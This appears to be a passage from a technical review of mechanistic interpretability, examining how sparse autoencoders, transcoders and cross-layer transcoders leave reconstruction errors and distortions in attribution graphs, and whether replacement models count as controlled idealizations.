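Related experiments give some support to the idea that sparse features leave out part of the structure of activations. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Interim research report*, found that real activations sit on plateaus, meaning that a small random change to a real activation affects the output less than the same change to an artificial one. According to *Finding features in transformers*, theory predicts something similar, because a model that stores many features in superposition has to tolerate small amounts of interference between them.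 *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that artificial activations built from SAE features lacked the plateaus, even when they imitated the statistics and geometry of real combinations. These artificial activations may have lacked structure that no sparse sum can express, or they may have missed a rule about which features occur together, which a better imitation might capture.

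### How much of the error is predictable

Engels and colleagues tried to separate the components of the error. If a missing feature has its own direction, a linear function can compute its contribution from the activation. Introduced error depends on which features cross their thresholds, so a linear function should mostly fail to predict it. They therefore fitted the best linear map from activations to error vectors and tested it on held-out activations.

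For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, a linear map from the activations explained between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error vectors, which the paper summarizes as about half. A linear function predicted the squared length of the error much better, explaining 70 to 95 percent of its variance in nearly all cases. The activation could therefore usually be used to predict the size of the error, but only partly its direction. Larger and smaller SAEs also had large errors on mostly the same tokens.

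The most informative result is that, in the middle layers of both Gemma models, SAEs with more features had a smaller linear part of the error when the number of active features stayed the same. The nonlinear part hardly changed. We would expect this if the linear part includes missing features and the nonlinear part is mostly error that the SAE introduces. In other layers, the nonlinear part shrank a little. Total error also seemed to be leveling off above the nonlinear part, which suggests that some of the linear part is dense structure and would remain even in a very large SAE.

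To check this reading, Engels and colleagues treated an SAE's reconstructions as if they were real activations and ran them through the SAE again. This let them hide features and add noise in known amounts. Their estimates of dense structure and introduced error correlated with the true amounts at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. The method worked less well on sums of random vectors, so it depends on real activations resembling what SAEs produce.

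Other tests on the two parts gave less clear results. New SAEs trained on each part of one SAE's errors left 54 percent of the variance unexplained for the linear part and 59 percent for the nonlinear part. The features from the linear part were also about 5 percentage points more interpretable. Both differences are in the expected direction, but one might have expected a much wider gap if one part consisted mostly of undiscovered features and the other mostly of mistakes.

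Engels and colleagues also replaced the SAE's encoder with a slower procedure that searches for a good combination of features for each activation. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. In the example with two features, a better encoder would have removed the error completely. The nonlinear part in real SAEs therefore probably doesn't come mainly from features that fire when they shouldn't. It could come from wrong directions in the decoder or from nonlinear structure in the model itself.

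A dictionary can also have a modest error and still miss most of the features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test of SAEs on artificial data with known features. The SAEs explained 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 9 percent of the features.

The percentages for SAEs don't carry over directly to transcoders. When an SAE lacks a feature, the resulting error is roughly linear in the SAE's input. Because an MLP is nonlinear, a feature missing from a transcoder may cause an error that no linear function of the MLP's input could predict. One could instead try to predict the error from the MLP's output.

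In Gemma 2 9B, the outputs of SAEs on earlier parts of the model predicted up to about 10 percent of the error in layer 20. This result could be useful for attribution graphs, because part of what error nodes contain follows from features already in the graph, even though error nodes have no incoming edges.

### What happens without the error nodes

Marks and colleagues tested how much their circuits for subject-verb agreement depended on errors. They measured a circuit's faithfulness as

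(m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m is how strongly the model prefers one verb form to the other. M is the full model, C is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced by its average value over the data, and ∅ is the model with everything replaced. A score of 1 means the circuit alone does as well as the full model.

When the researchers removed the error nodes for the residual stream, performance broke down, and even large circuits could not match the full model. Removing the errors of MLPs and attention did less harm. The researchers found this unsurprising because information that the residual stream's SAE misses has no other route, whereas an MLP's output is only one contribution to the stream. The errors could not fully substitute for the features, though, since removing a few features from the circuit eliminated the model's performance on the task even with every error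 node in place.

The same difficulty appears when researchers use many SAEs at once. According to *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B*, the accumulated errors "all but destroy model performance". Error nodes solve this problem, but they let through information that no feature encodes. This creates a perverse incentive because a worse SAE leaves more of its input to the error node, which may make a circuit that includes the node look more faithful.

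### Restoring features after removing the errors

In 2025, a team at AI Safety Camp, where small groups carry out research projects, investigated what error nodes do in one circuit. They used Gemma 2 2B and publicly available SAEs. The model had to choose the right verb after phrases such as "The girls that the assistants hate", where the verb has to agree with "girls".

The team began with a circuit diagram that Marks and colleagues had published for this model. At the last word of the phrase, error nodes in successive layers of the residual stream had strong connections to one another, and they led up to a feature for plural subjects in layer 18. The team guessed that the model assembles this feature over several layers and that SAEs trained on single layers miss the unfinished stages. They tested the idea in two steps:

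1. Replace the residual-stream errors at the last word with their averages, in every layer except the final two. This reduced faithfulness to 0.13.
2. Leave the errors in that state, but set selected features back to the values they have in the undisturbed model.

If the errors matter only because they help to compute those features, the second step should bring faithfulness back to 1. Restoring the plural-subject feature alone was not enough, but restoring about 25 features in layers 18 and 19 brought faithfulness back to roughly 0.75 to 0.9, depending on the version of the experiment. Restoring only features in layers 16 and 17 made little difference.

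Most of the errors' effect on the verb therefore seems to pass through a fairly small set of features that the SAEs represent. A graph of this circuit would contain those features but would not show how the model computed them. The errors might hold unfinished versions of the same features, or entirely different features that the SAEs missed and that feed into layer 18. Either would produce the same recovery, so the experiment doesn't establish which is right. The team acknowledged this and noted that a second path might run through the errors alone. They hoped to test their guess with dictionaries that span several layers, but they did not manage to train good ones.

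A reader proposed a more mundane explanation. Without its error, a reconstruction may be so unlike a normal activation that later layers malfunction, and the error may only prevent this. The team replied that errors copied from a sentence with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse, pushed the model toward the other verb form, so they must carry information about the sentence. This rules out noise unrelated to the input, but introduced error also depends on the input. If a feature misfires only in sentences with plural subjects, the error that cancels it will differ between singular and plural sentences. Repeating the experiment separately for the linearly predictable part of the error and for the rest, as the reader suggested, would help distinguish these cases.

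The exact numbers are less trustworthy than the general pattern. Faithfulness is a ratio, and it can take absurd values when the model hardly prefers either verb form, because the denominator is then close to zero. To remove these outliers, the team kept only the 16,433 of 50,538 prompts on which the model was confident. This lowered the average faithfulness of a sample circuit of about 1,000 nodes from 0.83 to 0.53. The remaining scores fell into two clusters. The circuit worked well on about half the prompts and failed almost completely on the others, so a respectable average can hide many failures.

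What replaces an error also matters. An average preserves whatever all the sentences in the data have in common, such as their grammatical structure, while a zero removes that too. When the team removed the errors of a few neighboring layers, zeros did more damage than averages, which suggests that the errors contain information shared by all these sentences. In the restoration experiment, however, faithfulness recovered further with zeros than with averages, reaching 1.0 with 100 features in layers 16 to 19. The team found this counterintuitive.

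Removing error nodes one at a time can make each look unimportant even if the group is essential, because when researchers disable one component of a model, others often compensate, an effect called self-repair. Removing the errors from a few neighboring early layers had only mild effects, but removing those from layers 11 to 18 together reduced faithfulness to about 0.3.

The team also trained linear classifiers on error vectors, for example to detect whether a statement about a city was true. At first the classifiers did better on the errors than on the full residual stream, but this advantage disappeared with a better training method, so the result doesn't suggest that certain information collects in the errors.

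These results are for SAEs on the residual stream, while the error nodes in attribution graphs record errors in MLP outputs. The team found, as Marks and colleagues had, that removing MLP and attention errors did much less damage than removing residual-stream errors. A typical error node in an attribution graph therefore probably matters less than those in this experiment. Together, the error nodes still matter a great deal, since replacement models without error terms often disagree with the original model.

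### How far size predicts effect

Engels and colleagues provide the best evidence that larger errors do more damage. They replaced layer 20 activations in Gemma 2 9B with the SAE's reconstruction plus either the linear or the nonlinear part of the error. Each part recovered lost accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part.

The relation breaks down when one compares different places in a model. Marks and colleagues list how much of the variance each SAE for Pythia-70M left unexplained, and how much the model's loss (its average error in predicting the next token) rose when they used the reconstruction. Four of these SAEs show how widely the two figures can diverge:

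| Reconstructed activation | Variance unexplained | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attention output, layer 4 | 17% | 0.01 |
| MLP output, layer 1 | 15% | 0.06 |
| MLP output, layer 2 | 1% | 0.11 |
| Residual stream, layer 3 | 4% | 0.58 |

The largest percentage goes with the smallest increase in loss, partly because percentages don't show absolute size. Four percent of the variance in the residual stream may be more than 17 percent of the variance in one attention output. Error nodes from different layers appear side by side in a graph, but their percentages can't be used to rank them.

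The effect of an error also depends on the dictionary's training objective. Besides ordinary SAEs, Lee and Heimersheim examined end-to-end SAEs, which learn to preserve the model's output probabilities and need not reproduce the activation closely. These SAEs make large errors that have little effect. When Lee and Heimersheim moved activations along the direction of such an error, the output barely changed up to a distance of about 50, then changed sharply. Two real activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average. So even along one fixed direction, doubling the size of an error can change the output very little or a great deal, depending on whether the increase crosses that threshold.

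In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found a similar gap for transcoders. As an alternative to a transcoder, they used the MLP's own neurons, keeping only the most active ones at each token and setting the rest to zero. They counted a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate units. On Gemma 3 4B, this initially gave an FVU above 100 percent, which is worse than always guessing the average output. After they trained a linear map to correct the pruned output, the FVU was still higher than that of transcoders, but the KL divergence from the original model's predictions was lower. The same pattern appeared in other models. Adding further terms to the correction improved the FVU again but not the predictions.

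They conclude that transcoders reconstruct some structure that is irrelevant to the model's behavior. However, they trained their corrections partly on KL divergence and mention no such training for the transcoders, so some of the neurons' advantage may come from the training objective. The improvement in FVU without better predictions is harder to explain this way, since both versions of the correction had the same objective.

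Irrelevant structure may still be meaningful. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested 1,500 two-word phrases and, for each, looked for the transcoder feature that detected it best. In 76 percent of cases, the text on which that feature fired most strongly contained the phrase, while for neurons the figure was close to zero. Detecting one rare phrase makes little difference to predictions averaged over ordinary text, but it could decide the output on a prompt that contains the phrase.

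The replacement score can also be higher for the dictionary with less accurate predictions. With 10 to 100 active units per token, graphs built from neurons scored lower than graphs built from one public set of transcoders for Gemma models, meaning that a smaller share of the influence in the neuron graphs came from the prompt's tokens.

A transcoder's features, and therefore the division between features and error, also depend heavily on chance. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting values. Of about a million features in one transcoder, only 22,000 had a close match in the other. They didn't compare error vectors, but their result makes it likely that some of what a transcoder's error nodes contain is specific to its training run.

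Error size is a reasonable guide to the average effect of errors at one place in a model, with dictionaries of the same type. It is much less reliable for comparing layers or training methods, and it is a poor guide to the effect of a single error vector. When Gurnee compared the SAE's error at individual tokens with 500 random errors of the same length, the damage from the SAE's error ranged from about the random errors' average to far above it.

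## Distortions that error nodes do not record

A graph can have tiny error nodes and still misdescribe the model. If a transcoder produces the same output as the MLP but computes it differently, its error node is zero, because error nodes record only differences in output. They also don't record the omission of anything that was never part of an MLP's output, such as why an attention head attended to one word and not another.

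### A feature that the original lacks

The simplest example comes from Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, an informal note whose results Olah calls very preliminary. The original model in this case takes a list of numbers and returns their absolute values. Two neurons for each number are enough to do this exactly:

yᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ) + ReLU(−xᵢ)

In the training data, each xᵢ is either 0 or a random number between −1 and 1. A transcoder trained on these data with a tanh sparsity penalty learns almost exactly the same two features for each number.

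Olah then added one input that occurs again and again, p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …). At 5 percent of the data, this was enough to make the transcoder learn a new feature, whose contribution to the output is

p · ReLU(λ p·x − b)

with λ and b as learned numbers. The feature activates on p and outputs p. The original model handles every number separately and has nothing of the kind. Meanwhile, the transcoder's features for the first three numbers had shifted so that they no longer activated on p.

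When λ is 1 and b is 2, the new feature is p · ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2). On p it has activation 1 and outputs exactly p, so the error node is zero. The sparsity penalty favors this solution because it uses one active feature where the faithful solution uses three. But the graph for p would trace the second output back to all three inputs equally, when in the original it depends only on x₂. If x₁ drops to 0.9, the original returns (0.9, 1, 1) in the first three places, while the transcoder returns (0.9, 0.9, 0.9).

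Olah gives two conditions for a transcoder to memorize something that the original did not: an input must recur in the transcoder's training data, and there must be pressure toward sparsity. Real training text meets the first condition because it is full of licenses, slogans and boilerplate. But language models memorize such passages too, and a feature for a passage the model memorized would be correct. We can't tell from the feature alone whether the model memorized the passage or only the transcoder did.

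A transcoder has to match the original model after every layer, which gives some protection against learning a different mechanism. Olah compares this to sorting algorithms. Two algorithms may produce the same sorted list by different methods, but if their memory has to match after every step, they are probably the same algorithm. The absolute-value model shows that the mechanism can still differ within a single step.

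### Matching the slopes

Small changes to the input expose the memorized feature, so Olah proposes to include them in training. The Jacobian of a layer is a table that gives, for each output and each input, how much the output changes per small change in the input. At p, the part of the original's Jacobian that concerns the first three numbers has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. With the memorized feature, all nine entries are ones. Olah adds a penalty for the difference:

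‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

This penalty is the sum of the squared differences between entries. It is 6 for the memorized feature and 0 for the faithful solution. Real MLPs have thousands of inputs and outputs, so computing the whole table would take far too much computation. One can instead draw a random vector v and compute ‖J_MLP v − J_transcoder v‖², which is proportional to the full penalty on average. In the example, if each of the three entries of v is +1 or −1 at random, the result is 12 a quarter of the time and 4 otherwise, which averages to 6.

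The penalty removed the memorized feature from the toy model, although the features for the three numbers stayed slightly off. One of the two limits Olah names is that a transcoder can get around the penalty with features that have large weights and a very negative constant. These features have steep slopes but are barely active, so an ordinary sparsity penalty adds little for them. The tanh penalty discourages this.

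The other limit is harder to remove. If a model spreads one feature over ten neurons that also serve other features, Olah expects the Jacobian to contain one strong component for that feature and nine weak ones for whatever else those neurons do. The weak components are by-products of superposition, and a transcoder that reproduced them would be modeling interference. So the transcoder shouldn't match the Jacobian perfectly, and nobody knows how closely it should.

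Transcoders for real models do not match the MLP's Jacobian well. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, measured the agreement in the 18-layer model from *Circuit Tracing* and found that it appeared to get worse as transcoders grew. Perturbation experiments on the same model also suggest this. Part of the mismatch is built in, because a transcoder with 50 active features can respond to small changes in at most 50 independent directions, whereas the MLP may respond in many more. The paper proposes a dictionary in which each active unit applies a small matrix instead of adding one fixed vector, which matched the Jacobian substantially better for the same number of active units. Shabalin and Piotrowski add that the agreement transcoders do achieve comes mostly from features that copy a single neuron.

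Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared a transcoder with a known answer. They trained a five-layer language model on children's stories and allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP to be active at a time. The output of an MLP is then a sum of eight known vectors, which a transcoder ought to recover. Their transcoder had as many features as the MLP has neurons, and its normalized error was only 0.01. Yet the average cosine similarity between a true vector and its closest match in the transcoder was 0.709, an angle of about 45 degrees. Random vectors would reach about 0.24, so the transcoder had learned a lot, but much less than one would expect from an error of 1 percent. Some of the gap may come from rarely active neurons, which count fully in this average but hardly affect the error.

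### Skipped steps

Cross-layer transcoders can go wrong in a further way, because their features contribute directly to every later layer. Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, set the weights of a small network by hand so that its circuit was known. The network has four inputs, each +1 or −1, and computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if its two inputs differ. It does so in two layers:

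Layer 1: e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Layer 2: i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

If a and b differ, either e or f is 1, and if they are equal, e and f are both 0. The values of g and h depend on c and d in the same way. The sum therefore reaches 2, and i reaches 1, only if a differs from b and c differs from d.

The researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly without activating any feature in the second. Eight features in the first layer served as a lookup table. Four of them each activated on one of the four inputs for which the answer is true, and wrote both the intermediate values and the final answer. The other four activated on inputs in which one of the pairs matched. A per-layer transcoder, whose features can only write to their own layer, learned the real second step.

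For the input (1, −1, 1, −1), the CLT's graph runs from the inputs through one feature to the answer, and every error node is zero. In the original model, the answer depends on e and g, and setting e to 0 lowers i from 1 to 0. The CLT has no path from e to i, so it predicts that i stays at 1. The error nodes would show this mistake only if someone recomputed them after the intervention.

Sparsity favors the shortcut because letting an already active feature write to additional layers has little effect on how sparse the model is measured to be. If training limits the number of active features, extra decoder vectors don't count toward the limit. The penalty that Ameisen and colleagues use does depend on the decoder vectors, but it uses the length of the single vector formed by concatenating them. Four vectors of length 1 then have a joint length of √4 = 2, while four separate features with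 one such vector each add up to 4. Lange and colleagues suggest adding up the lengths layer by layer, so that both would count as 4. They had not tested this, but a reader who had tried it on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were distributed over the layers. The tanh in the penalty may be the reason, since it makes the length of the decoder vectors nearly irrelevant for strongly active features.

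### Evidence for skipped steps in real models

Nobody knows the true circuits of a real language model, so the evidence from real models is indirect. Lange and colleagues trained CLTs and per-layer transcoders on the smallest GPT-2. In the CLT, the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while the per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers.

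Results for a larger model are more mixed. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the CLT of Zhuo and colleagues also used more features in the early layers than the difficulty of reconstructing those layers would warrant (13.8 in layer 3), and they give the same explanation. But it used the most features in layer 16, and between layers 5 and 27 the number of features closely tracked how hard each layer was to reconstruct, with a correlation of 0.85. A CLT with JumpReLU peaked in the same layer. CLTs therefore don't always crowd their features into the first layers, but steps could still go missing in the last layers, because these relied partly on features from earlier ones.

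Lange and colleagues also compared graphs for Gemma 2 2B. With a CLT, nearly all of the direct contribution to the output came from features in the first two layers, but with per-layer transcoders it came from all layers about equally. Two problems weaken this comparison. A CLT feature counts toward the layer where it takes its input, so a concept that merely persists through the model would produce the same pattern as a skipped computation. Different groups also trained the CLT and the per-layer transcoders.

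Their most vivid example is the MIT software license, which Gemma 2 2B has memorized. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", the model continues with "sell". In the graph from per-layer transcoders, two groups of features together produce this word, one for "sell" and related words and one for lists of verbs in the present tense. Turning the second group negative made the model write "selling" instead. Doing the same on a license that the researchers had made up produced forms such as "publishing", so these features aren't specific to the memorized text.

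Lange and colleagues found no counterpart of the verb features in the CLT's graph, which connects the output mostly to features in the first two layers. A reader of that graph would conclude that the model looks up the memorized sentence, whereas the per-layer graph suggests that the model relies heavily on general grammar. They concede that the CLT could be right about the license and the per-layer transcoders wrong, but the interventions are evidence against this because they show that the original model responds to the verb features.

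Ameisen and colleagues had noticed a similar case. In the per-layer transcoder graph for the Copenhagen prompt, features for the city also activated a feature for Denmark, and the city and country features then reinforced each other over several layers. The CLT graph showed none of this back-and-forth, and its average path length was 2.3, compared with 3.7 for the per-layer graph.

The toy model drew objections when the team presented it online. One reader asked for inputs on which the CLT and the original give different answers, and suggested trying values other than +1 and −1. This reader thought an unfaithful circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on unfamiliar inputs. The team liked the test but did not accept this criterion. They replied that two circuits can agree on every input and still work differently, just as one can multiply by repeated addition or by the method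 taught in school.

The toy function supports them. The four features ReLU(±(a − b) ± (c − d) − 3), one for each choice of signs, sum to i on the 16 training inputs and whenever all four inputs lie anywhere between −1 and 1. The sum differs from i only outside that range. For example, with a = b, c = 1.5 and d = −1.5, the original gives 1 and the four features give 0. The CLT may have learned different weights, but this example shows that a shortcut can pass the proposed test, even though setting e to 0 immediately reveals it.

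Another reader doubted that it matters which circuit we see if one layer can perform the task, and thought the license example showed only that the CLT had missed a feature. The team answered that a CLT is meant to show how the original model solved the task, and that the missing feature is a systematic error if the training objective rewards leaving it out. This answer is convincing for anyone who uses a graph to choose interventions, because a graph that skips a step gives wrong predictions of their effects.

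Lange and colleagues recommend detecting a skipped step in a real model by cutting the connection between two layers for the feature in question. The behavior should persist if the later layer only adds to an existing feature, and break if the later layer needs the earlier layer's result to compute something new. Comparing the graphs from a CLT and from per-layer transcoders is less conclusive but can show where to look.

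### Fixed attention patterns

An attribution graph leaves out how attention patterns came about, and better transcoders could not change this. Ameisen and colleagues found many prompts for which this omission makes a graph essentially useless. One is "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". The graph correctly shows features for the word "Sally" leading directly to the output "Sally", but it omits the interesting part, which is how the model used the word "Aunt" before "Sally" to pick that name out from all the earlier words.

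Their other example is a multiple-choice question about the year in which World War II ended, with 1945 as option B. The graph traces the answer "B" to a feature for text that follows "(B)", but does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct.

Neither omission can appear in an error node. Suppose a head gives "Sally" a weight of 0.9. The researcher copies this number from the original model, so it is exact, and multiplies the edge by it. The graph treats the number as a constant, so no edges show what produced it. The simplest way to reveal the omission is to change the features for "Aunt" in the original model and let the attention patterns respond. If the output changes far more than it does with the patterns fixed, the graph has left out something important.

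Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, fill much of this gap. Before an attention head settles on its weights, it calculates a score for each pair of positions:

score = x_q · W x_k

Here x_q is the residual stream at the position that receives information (the query), x_k is the residual stream at the position that may supply it (the key), and W is a fixed matrix that belongs to the head. The researchers write each x as a sum of SAE features, a constant vector and an error. Multiplying out turns the score into a sum of terms, each involving one item from the query side and one from the key side. With 100 active features on each side, 10,000 of these terms are feature pairs, and the researchers inspect the largest.

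In the Sally example, the important heads combined two rules of thumb, favoring names of any kind and favoring names of aunts and uncles in particular. Earlier heads had marked "Sally" as an aunt's name by copying information from the word before it. When the researchers removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features from the key side of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common aunt names instead. In the multiple-choice example, the heads attended to features for correct answers. Suppressing these features on option B and adding them to another option changed the model's choice.

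The method also uncovered a circuit that a graph with fixed attention would have hidden completely. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers yes when asked whether the color of a banana is yellow, and no when asked whether it is red. In both cases, the features behind the answer receive input from fairly similar features at the word "banana", but one set of heads carries the information when the color fits the fruit and another set carries it when the color doesn't.

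These explanations are also incomplete. A position's attention weight depends on the other positions' scores as well as its own. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, the first gets a weight of 0.88, but if the second score rises to 2, the first position's weight drops to 0.5. To work out which heads contribute to an edge, Kamath and colleagues also had to switch from transcoders to SAEs at every layer, so influence through the MLPs is no longer linear. Error nodes also reappear, and in the multiple-choice example they hid the inputs from other tokens that would have shown how the "correct answer" features arise.

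Other researchers replace the attention heads themselves. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) introduces Lorsa, which does for attention roughly what a transcoder does for an MLP, and combines it with transcoders to trace how a two-layer model repeats earlier text. The OpenMOSS team at Fudan University has since extended this approach to Qwen3-1.7B. The graphs described in Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* have nodes for attention as well as for MLP features, and list the pairs of features that make an attention node attend from one position to another. Replacing the heads adds errors because the replacement is imperfect. Kamath and colleagues tried two methods that approximate the outputs of attention layers and found that error nodes came to dominate the graphs. Unlike a fixed attention pattern, though, an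 error node marks where the explanation fails.

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) similarly divides an attention score among the features its method identifies and reports how much remains unexplained. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) instead simplifies the model's attention through further training that leaves most attention connections with no effect. Across ten graphs, the resulting model needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions than ordinary GPT-2 to account for 90 percent of the influence through attention. Its graphs are easier to read, but they explain the retrained model rather than the original.

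### Features that stay silent

An attribution graph contains only active features, but a model's answer may depend on a feature being off. Ameisen and colleagues describe such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which has "can't answer" features. Features for well-known people and things suppress these "can't answer" features. Explaining why the model confidently makes up a fact requires knowing what switched them off.

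Suppose features for the question's format contribute +3 to a "can't answer" feature and features for a famous name contribute −5. The preactivation is −2, so the feature is inactive, and neither it nor its two incoming edges appear in the graph. With an unknown name, the preactivation would be +3 and the model might decline to answer. The error node does not record the famous name's suppression of the feature, because a feature that is correctly inactive causes no reconstruction error. If the feature should have been active and the transcoder missed it, its contribution would be part of the error.

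Researchers who already suspect that an inactive feature matters can add it to the graph by hand, but a dictionary may have tens of millions of them. Ameisen and colleagues found the relevant ones by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown names, such as Michael Jordan and an invented Michael Batkin, and focusing on features active in at least one prompt from each pair. They also suggest ablating active features and noting which inactive ones become active.

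Looking at connections across many prompts does not solve the problem. The dictionary contains huge numbers of connections between features that never interact in practice, and one way to filter them out is to weight each connection by how often its two features are active together:

weight = V · average(aₛ aₜ) / average(aₜ)

V is the fixed virtual weight from feature s to feature t, and aₛ and aₜ are their activations. If s always suppresses t to zero, the product aₛaₜ is zero on every prompt, so the filter gives the connection a weight of zero, however strong the suppression is.

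### Labels that are too coarse

Researchers have to name a graph's features themselves, usually by reading passages on which each feature is active. Ameisen and colleagues consider these names typically much too coarse. They could check this for addition because there are only 10,000 two-digit problems, few enough to run them all. From text examples alone, they had taken one feature to mean "the sum ends in 5". Running every problem showed that the feature is active only when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, so it would be inactive for 32 + 53, even though that sum also ends in 5.

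The difference matters for the explanation. With the wrong label, the graph appears to show that the model already has the last digit of the sum, when the feature is only one entry in a table that later features combine. There is a mathematical reason to expect such entries. A feature that simply adds up what it receives from each number must satisfy

h(1, 4) + h(2, 3) = h(1, 3) + h(2, 4)

where h is the preactivation for a pair of numbers. If the feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, the left side is positive, so it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 (taking its threshold as zero). No feature can recognize "the sum is 5" in one step.

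Labels for ordinary language are harder to check. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all of them, as one labeled "say 'during'" should be. They found none, and features in larger dictionaries tended to be even more specialized. The problem may be worse for attention. According to the Transformer Circuits Thread page on HeadVis, a tool for visualizing attention heads, a head's behavior on broad data can look quite different from its behavior on a specific dataset.

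A wrong label can't show up in an error node, because renaming a feature changes none of the numbers in the graph. Testing the label's predictions on text that wasn't used to choose it can expose the mistake. Lange and colleagues had a language model write 20 prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and 20 without. The verb features from the license example were active at the expected places in 11 of the prompts with lists and in none of the others, so they respond to only some such lists.

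## Whether recording the error makes the replacement model a controlled idealization

The best case for calling the replacement model a controlled idealization has five premises:

1. The simplification is deliberate. Researchers swap each MLP for a sparse sum of features because people can read the sum.
2. They know where it falls short, because the graph has a separate error node for every layer and token.
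3. They know by how much, because each error vector is an exact difference and not an estimate.
4. Better dictionaries make the error smaller.
5. An idealization is controlled if it is deliberate and people know where it falls short, know by how much, and can reduce the shortfall.

This argument is a reconstruction. Ameisen and colleagues don't make it, and the philosophers who have written about idealization in AI explanations discuss older methods.

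The first four premises are roughly true, but the fifth is not. Climate modelers who used flux adjustments also simplified on purpose. They knew the adjustment for every place and season, and they needed smaller adjustments as their models improved. But they couldn't say how far the errors behind the adjustments distorted the warming they predicted. A defender of the argument therefore needs a stricter fifth premise, such as the four tests, which require that one can identify the distortion, know its size, have a principled route to correcting it, and bound its effect on the conclusion.

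### Explanations of AI systems as idealizations

In *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, Fleisher (2022) defends methods such as LIME, which uses a simple equation to explain a single decision by a classifier. To explain why a model rejected a loan application, LIME makes many slightly altered copies of the application and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear equation to the decisions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The equation shows which features mattered most. In one case, LIME showed that a classifier was telling wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture.

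Critics call such explanations rationalizations, because the equation computes a different function from the model and sometimes gives different answers. Fleisher accepts both points but argues that the explanations can still provide real understanding, since respectable scientific models have the same two defects. For example, the ideal gas law describes molecules that never interact, and a model of why vampire bats feed neighbors that found no food assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually.

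To tell an idealization from a mistake, Fleisher looks for three signs in an otherwise successful model. The falsehood makes the model simple enough to grasp. It marks what doesn't matter, often with an obviously false value, such as zero for the forces between molecules. It also suppresses some real causes so that the cause of interest stands out.

Attribution graphs show two of these signs fairly clearly. They are much simpler than the model and leave out most of what happens on a prompt in order to trace the path to one output. But an error node does the opposite of flagging. A competent reader learns from the zero in the ideal gas law that the forces are unimportant, whereas an error node marks a place where something that may well matter is missing. The frozen attention patterns look more like flagging, since the graph treats them as constants, but they matter a great deal on prompts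 like the one about Aunt Sally.

Even with all three signs, the replacement model might not be controlled. Fleisher sets aside the distinction between Galilean idealizations and minimalist ones, which keep only the most important causes. Fleisher doesn't need it to answer the critics, because they claimed that methods like LIME can't provide any real understanding.

Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects that Fleisher shows only what these methods aim for, not whether they succeed. Sullivan provisionally treats the methods as minimalist idealizations, which may distort only what makes no difference to the result, and turns that requirement into testable rules. The "map" rule requires the explanation and the model to give the same output for every input. The "elimination" rule applies to one decision at a time and requires the original model to reach the same decision after everything the explanation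 treats as irrelevant is removed. Either rule can be weakened to hold only with some minimum probability.

LIME fails the map rule. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method of LIME's type reached nearly 85 percent agreement with the model, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knew of no experiment that tests elimination.

Evidence already exists for replacement models. The uncorrected replacement model leaves out the error everywhere, so running it comes close to an elimination test of the claim that the errors don't matter. It gave the original model's top token on only half of a set of fairly hard prompts, and Sullivan thinks that even 80 percent may be too low to show that an explanation has captured the causes of a decision. The local replacement model's exact match on its one prompt is not evidence, because any dictionary would produce it.

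Researchers therefore can't defend the errors in general as harmless distortions of the minimalist kind. To count as a legitimate idealization, the replacement model has to meet the Galilean standard, which allows harmful distortions as long as someone can correct for them.

### Knowing where the distortion is and how large it is

The replacement model does best on the first two tests. A researcher can name the step that introduces the distortion, just as a physicist can point to the step that replaces sin φ with φ. The researcher also has the undistorted MLP, including all its weights.

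Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, doubt that this kind of knowledge is possible for neural networks. Economists who build a simplified model choose what to leave out, so they have some idea of when the omission will matter. We don't know how a neural network gets from input to output, so according to Knoks and Raleigh we can't tell in which respects an explanation simplifies it. They agree with Fleisher that simplified explanations can provide understanding in principle, but think the worry will remain until someone finds a principled way to tell useful simplifications from oversimplifications.

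They are thinking mainly of methods like LIME, which use only the model's inputs and outputs. Error nodes answer only part of the worry, by marking every place where the sparse sum and the MLP produce different outputs. Researchers chose to use a sparse sum, but they didn't choose which concepts it would miss. Those omissions are by-products of training, and the researcher learns of them only as unlabeled vectors. If a transcoder produces the right output by the wrong mechanism, as in the toy models that skip a step, the researcher doesn't even get a vector. The replacement model therefore passes the first test for the location of the distortion but not for its content.

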